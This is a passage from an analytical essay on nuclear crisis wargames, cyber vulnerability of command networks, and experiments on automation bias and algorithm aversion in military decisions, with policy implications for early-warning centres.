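Many vulnerable teams also tried to get around the problem by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to machines. The team response form, reproduced in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had no box for either choice, so the evidence comes only from passages in the written plans, and rates cannot be compared between conditions. One team planned to emphasize "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear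 attack or lost the war. One player wrote that the vulnerability encouraged both autonomy and a return to analogue equipment.

The most dangerous plan came from a team in the milder crisis, which told its lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. The team planned to tell Other State about this order. In the same crisis, 45 percent of the teams with only an exploit chose to use it. If one of those teams had faced the team with this plan and ignored or disbelieved the announcement, its cyberattack could have started a nuclear war in a crisis where no team chose to use nuclear weapons.

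### Confidence in an untried weapon

In the invasion, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty would use only a cyberattack on the command network, and 19 would combine one with other means, such as air strikes or special forces. The other four planned no cyberattack, and the organizers had given none of them an exploit.

Players most often told Schneider and colleagues that they had used the exploit to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought a cyberattack was less likely to escalate the crisis than other options, because it was covert. Some teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability felt they had to strike the enemy's network before the enemy struck theirs. Teams that didn't use the exploit mostly feared nuclear retaliation or wanted to save the exploit for later.

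Schneider and colleagues call the players overconfident because they trusted the exploit and played down the vulnerability, although the descriptions of both contained the same doubts. This is only partly fair, since the organizers had told the teams that the exploit would probably work, and it was reasonable to believe them. Better evidence of overconfidence is that some teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway, and some planned to repair a vulnerability that nobody knew how to fix.

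Real operators have more reason than the players did to doubt that a cyberattack will work. In an interview with The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Schneider explains that networks change constantly, so an attack that worked two hours ago may fail now. Leaders who have never run a cyberattack may not know this when someone proposes one.

### How far the game carries over

The players were closer to real decision-makers than the students who take part in many experiments. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, 16 percent were nuclear experts and 15 percent were cyber experts. Seventy-one percent were American. Some sessions took place at the Naval War College and at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and one brought together Indian and Pakistani specialists. Schneider told The Record that cyber and nuclear experts played the crises very similarly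 and differed mainly in the details of their plans.

The scenario was less realistic than the players because Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a worst case. They note that such a powerful exploit is unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralized network with few backups. The two states in the game were also equally strong. Schneider has since written that it would take little to push a state like North Korea, with a small arsenal and weaker conventional forces, to use nuclear weapons first. If so, the states with the most to fear may not show the restraint that the vulnerable teams did.

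Time matters even more. The two crises took about three hours, so each cabinet had over an hour to argue, and no missiles were on their way. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for wanting to use nuclear weapons. An American president facing incoming missiles would have a few minutes to decide, and nobody could overrule the decision.

The vulnerability in the game was also always a link that an enemy could cut. No team had to decide whether a warning on a screen was genuine, so the results are useful evidence about cutting but very limited evidence about spoofing or blinding.

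### A rival whose AI is a mystery

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes crisis games from early 2023 that varied what players knew about the enemy's AI. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. One group received an estimate of how extensively Purple State had built AI into its military and decision-making. The other group knew that Purple State had AI but not how it used the technology.

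Purple State followed a script. After an initial crisis, it launched limited missile strikes that killed four Green State advisers, and then conventional strikes on Green State itself, including its intelligence satellites and early-warning radars.

Players who knew about the rival's AI responded to the strikes on Green State with limited strikes, while players who did not know chose a heavier conventional response, which some of them defended as escalating in order to de-escalate. This difference was statistically significant. Knowing about the AI made no statistically significant difference to how players handled the initial crisis, which parts of the enemy's network they attacked, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

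The evidence for this result is weak. CSIS reports six main comparisons, and if none of the differences were real, there would still be about a 26 percent chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5 percent level. Players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so their answers were not independent. CSIS calls for more players, with more of them from outside the United States.

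Even so, the result is compatible with that of the larger wargame. People may hold back when they doubt their own weapons and respond more forcefully when they can't tell how an enemy will interpret a mild signal. If so, a state that secretly automates its network would make its rivals more aggressive.

Openness also carries risks. Players who knew about Purple State's AI discussed ways to spoof and confuse the software that advised its leaders. They wanted to slow the crisis down and give people time to respond, but such an attack could convince Purple State's leaders that a nuclear strike was coming. Other players worried that cutting the enemy's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old data.

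### Whether people check what a machine tells them

Most experiments on machine advice use simpler tasks. In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They saw each partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

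Respondents changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Those with a little background in AI had the highest predicted rate of switching after AI advice, at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Taking advice was often sensible, because respondents got barely half of the practice questions right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

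Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice questions answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
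| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials where the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. Military training is a plausible cause, but the cadets also answered three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common.

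Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, but the difference is probably smaller than the figures suggest. If 236 cadets each did five easier trials and got AI advice in 44 percent of them, that makes about 519 trials, and the study counts 516. So the total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. The finding about wrong advice still holds, because a cadet who switched to a wrong answer must have disagreed with the AI at first.

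Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). The young people in the public sample made almost no distinction. Giving more weight to tested software is good judgement in ordinary use, but it could be a weakness against an intruder, because software altered after testing still has its test certificate.

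There are two reasons to expect more automation bias in a warning centre than in these experiments. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and it is harder to persuade people to change an answer than to accept one. In a warning centre, the software's assessment usually comes first. Participants could also see the aircraft, while a duty team cannot directly see a missile on the other side of the world.

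### Soldiers who distrust the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a more realistic task. According to its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a close copy of a real AI system for choosing targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. This is the opposite of the automation bias that many people fear in such work. The aversion was strongest when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced it and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

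This is hard to reconcile with press reports that Israeli officers approved targets proposed by a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. People may behave more carefully when researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues think instead that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that officers' use of Lavender reflected the error rate their commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, an officer's trust in a machine matters less than his orders.

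The same person can trust a machine too little and also rely on it too much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the uncertain cases to people. Copying this policy in a warning centre would be a mistake, because a skilled forger would try to fake an attack that the software confidently judges to be real.

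### Accidents with opposite causes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the software that tracked aircraft and was supposed to tell friendly ones from enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. The crews could have intervened, but established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. Crews that left it on automatic were following instructions rather than being gullible, and training them about automation bias would not have changed those instructions.

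In 1988, the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot it down. A rule that people must always be able to overrule the machine would not have saved the airliner, and it would have prevented the Patriot accidents only if the crews had exercised that power.

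All three accidents involved a strike that should not have happened. Missing a real attack would be an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors because participants always gave their own answer before receiving advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. A warning screen that has correctly shown no attack for decades would seem very accurate, so officers might be slow to question it if an intruder blinded its sensors.

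### Telling people that someone may have tampered with the data

None of the aircraft trials involved an enemy who might have corrupted the advice. The closest evidence is that cadets followed an adviser's advice about half as often when it was still in testing. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, a warning that makes people ignore more of it will probably lead them to reject some correct advice as well as some incorrect advice.

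In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider recalls watching a screen in South Korea as a young lieutenant in the early 2000s, with orders to call the general if North Korea attacked. When a track appeared heading south, a more experienced colleague told her that only a few sensors were working at that time of day and that they tended to malfunction in certain ways. She could therefore doubt that one track and still trust the rest of the picture. With today's many sensors, she says, she would believe either everything or nothing.

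Her story suggests that the wording of a warning matters. An officer told that "hackers may be in the network" has no reason to check one feed before another, but an officer told that "someone may have altered the satellite feed since midnight" knows to compare that feed with the radars. Schneider wants operators to learn where their network's weaknesses are, so that they don't think it has none. They can learn this only if someone knows where the weaknesses are, and the vulnerable teams in the wargame did not.

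An experiment could test whether warning duty teams of possible tampering makes them check alerts more carefully or just distrust them in general. Suppose that in a simulation, teams given no warning confirm 95 of 100 real attacks and wrongly confirm 40 of 100 fake ones. If warned teams confirm 94 real attacks and 10 fakes, the warning has made them check more carefully. If they confirm the same number of fakes but only 60 real attacks, it has made them more distrustful of alerts in general.

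Explanations from the software might help officers judge a warning, but the evidence is mixed. Such explanations made the Israeli personnel more thoughtful. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite other research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The methods that worked best made people check the result independently. Kahn and colleagues, who studied accidents with cars and airliners as well as air defences, also recommend measures beyond the individual user, combining training, design and procedures.

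### Consequences for the three positions

The wargame supports one premise of the case for an automated response, that confidence in breaking a command network makes an attack more tempting. It doesn't show that automation would remove the temptation, because the game had no opponent to deter. The British survey by Schwartz and Horowitz doesn't settle this either, because its respondents couldn't disable the enemy's weapons. Schneider and colleagues instead recommend a network with more separate centres and more routes between them, so that attackers doubt their exploit will work. Researchers could compare the two remedies by running the game again, telling some exploit teams that Other State retaliates automatically and others that its orders travel by several independent routes. If both groups held back equally, the independent routes would be the better choice, because they don't add an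 automatic response that a false alarm could trigger.

The cadets seldom gave up a right answer when the machine's advice was wrong, which is some encouragement for people who want to automate warning but keep a human decision. To get the same benefit, a warning centre would have to follow the order of the experiment, with one officer looking at the direct sensor feeds and recording a judgement before seeing the software's conclusion. This would take perhaps a minute, and an officer looking at raw data might often have to answer "unclear", but the centre would have at least one opinion that the software had not influenced. The Patriot accidents suggest making this a standing order, since crews under pressure tend to follow their procedures.

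Critics of automation, who want leaders to have more time, can point out that the restraint in the wargame came from groups that had over an hour to talk. Leaders who wait also risk less by distrusting a true warning, because the submarines could still respond after an attack had landed, if an order could reach them.

These critics want governments to take the weakness of their networks seriously, but many of the wargame teams that did so gave launch authority to junior commanders or machines. A government told only that its network is vulnerable may do the same, so critics need to offer it another way to get an order through.
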